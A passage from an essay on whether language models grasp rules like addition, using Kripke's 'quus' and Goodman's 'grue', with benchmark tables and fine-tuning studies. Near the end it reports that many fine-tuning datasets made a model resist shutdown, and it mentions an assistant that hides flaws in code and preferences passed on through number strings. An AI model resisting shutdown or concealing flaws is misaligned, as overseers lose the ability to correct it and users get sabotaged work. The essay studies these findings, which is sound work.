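| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with labelled columns | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The last row shows the effect of labelling each digit with its column. The labels make it easier for the model to line up the digits in a long sum as it does in a short one, and this alignment is what the researchers think the two have in common. The labels contain no information about carrying, so they do not reveal the method of addition.

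Barman and colleagues also tested finding a rule separately from applying it. In one of their problems, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets some aside and sells the rest. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 such problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary quantities, but only 90 when the quantities were much larger, although the formula had not changed.

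In another test, models were given an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and asked to show every intermediate step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 of 100 right.

These are real failures of reliability, but they are weak evidence that the models had learned something like "quus". A quus-user consistently gives a specific answer to large sums that differs from the true total. A model that gets more digits wrong as the sums get longer looks more like a person who loses track of the carrying, and we don't conclude from such slips that the person means something else by "plus". We would have to look for a pattern in the wrong answers to tell the two apart. Barman and colleagues accept that their addition tests don't fully separate difficulty with applying the rule from difficulty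 with representing long numbers. The models were also either small or at least a year old, and they worked without a calculator.

Success would not have answered the sceptic either, because a model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly might still go wrong at 36 digits, and the same holds for any longer test. Barman and colleagues' argument against fixed benchmarks therefore applies to their own benchmark too, though a test that extends a rule in stages can at least rule out the versions of "quus" that differ from addition early on.

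### An alien predicate or a familiar one

"Written as a nineteenth-century person would write it" is a familiar predicate that people have long used to date letters and expose forgeries. They use it much as the model did, going from a few outdated words to the rest of a writer's world. The assistant that hides flaws in a program and gives bad advice about everything else is also familiar, at least from fiction. Here pretraining seems to have supplied entrenched human predicates, which fits the hopeful hypothesis. But a developer who wanted only old bird names would have meant a different predicate from the one the model used. Entrenchment had the same weakness in the number game, where it excluded the bizarre guesses but didn't decide between "odd" and "prime".

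If a predicate is familiar from human writing, models from different companies should project it from the same examples. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by training one small model, then tried them on five others. Of the datasets that produced a nineteenth-century persona, 85% had the same effect on all five. Among all the datasets, 84% of those whose effect three AI judges had guessed correctly worked on all five models, compared with 53% of those whose effect none had guessed. The less obvious effects may depend more on quirks of a particular model.

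Other results look stranger. Researchers have found that a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on strings of numbers that another model with that preference produced, though no human reader would connect the numbers with owls. The sports models gave low ratings to both gay marriage and ICE, a combination that doesn't belong to any common political outlook, and people would find it odd for someone to project such a predicate.

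It is also easy to find a familiar predicate when we look for one. The researchers scored the answers against descriptions of behaviours that people had thought of, such as "responds as if it lives in the nineteenth century". A model could match that description on every question they asked and depart from it on others, just as grue emeralds match green ones until t. Ye and colleagues found something similar in their own datasets. They built only 8 of the 64 datasets in their study of human predictions to make a model resist shutdown, but 67% of the 64 did so. They think fine-tuning made the model more willing to answer questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal.
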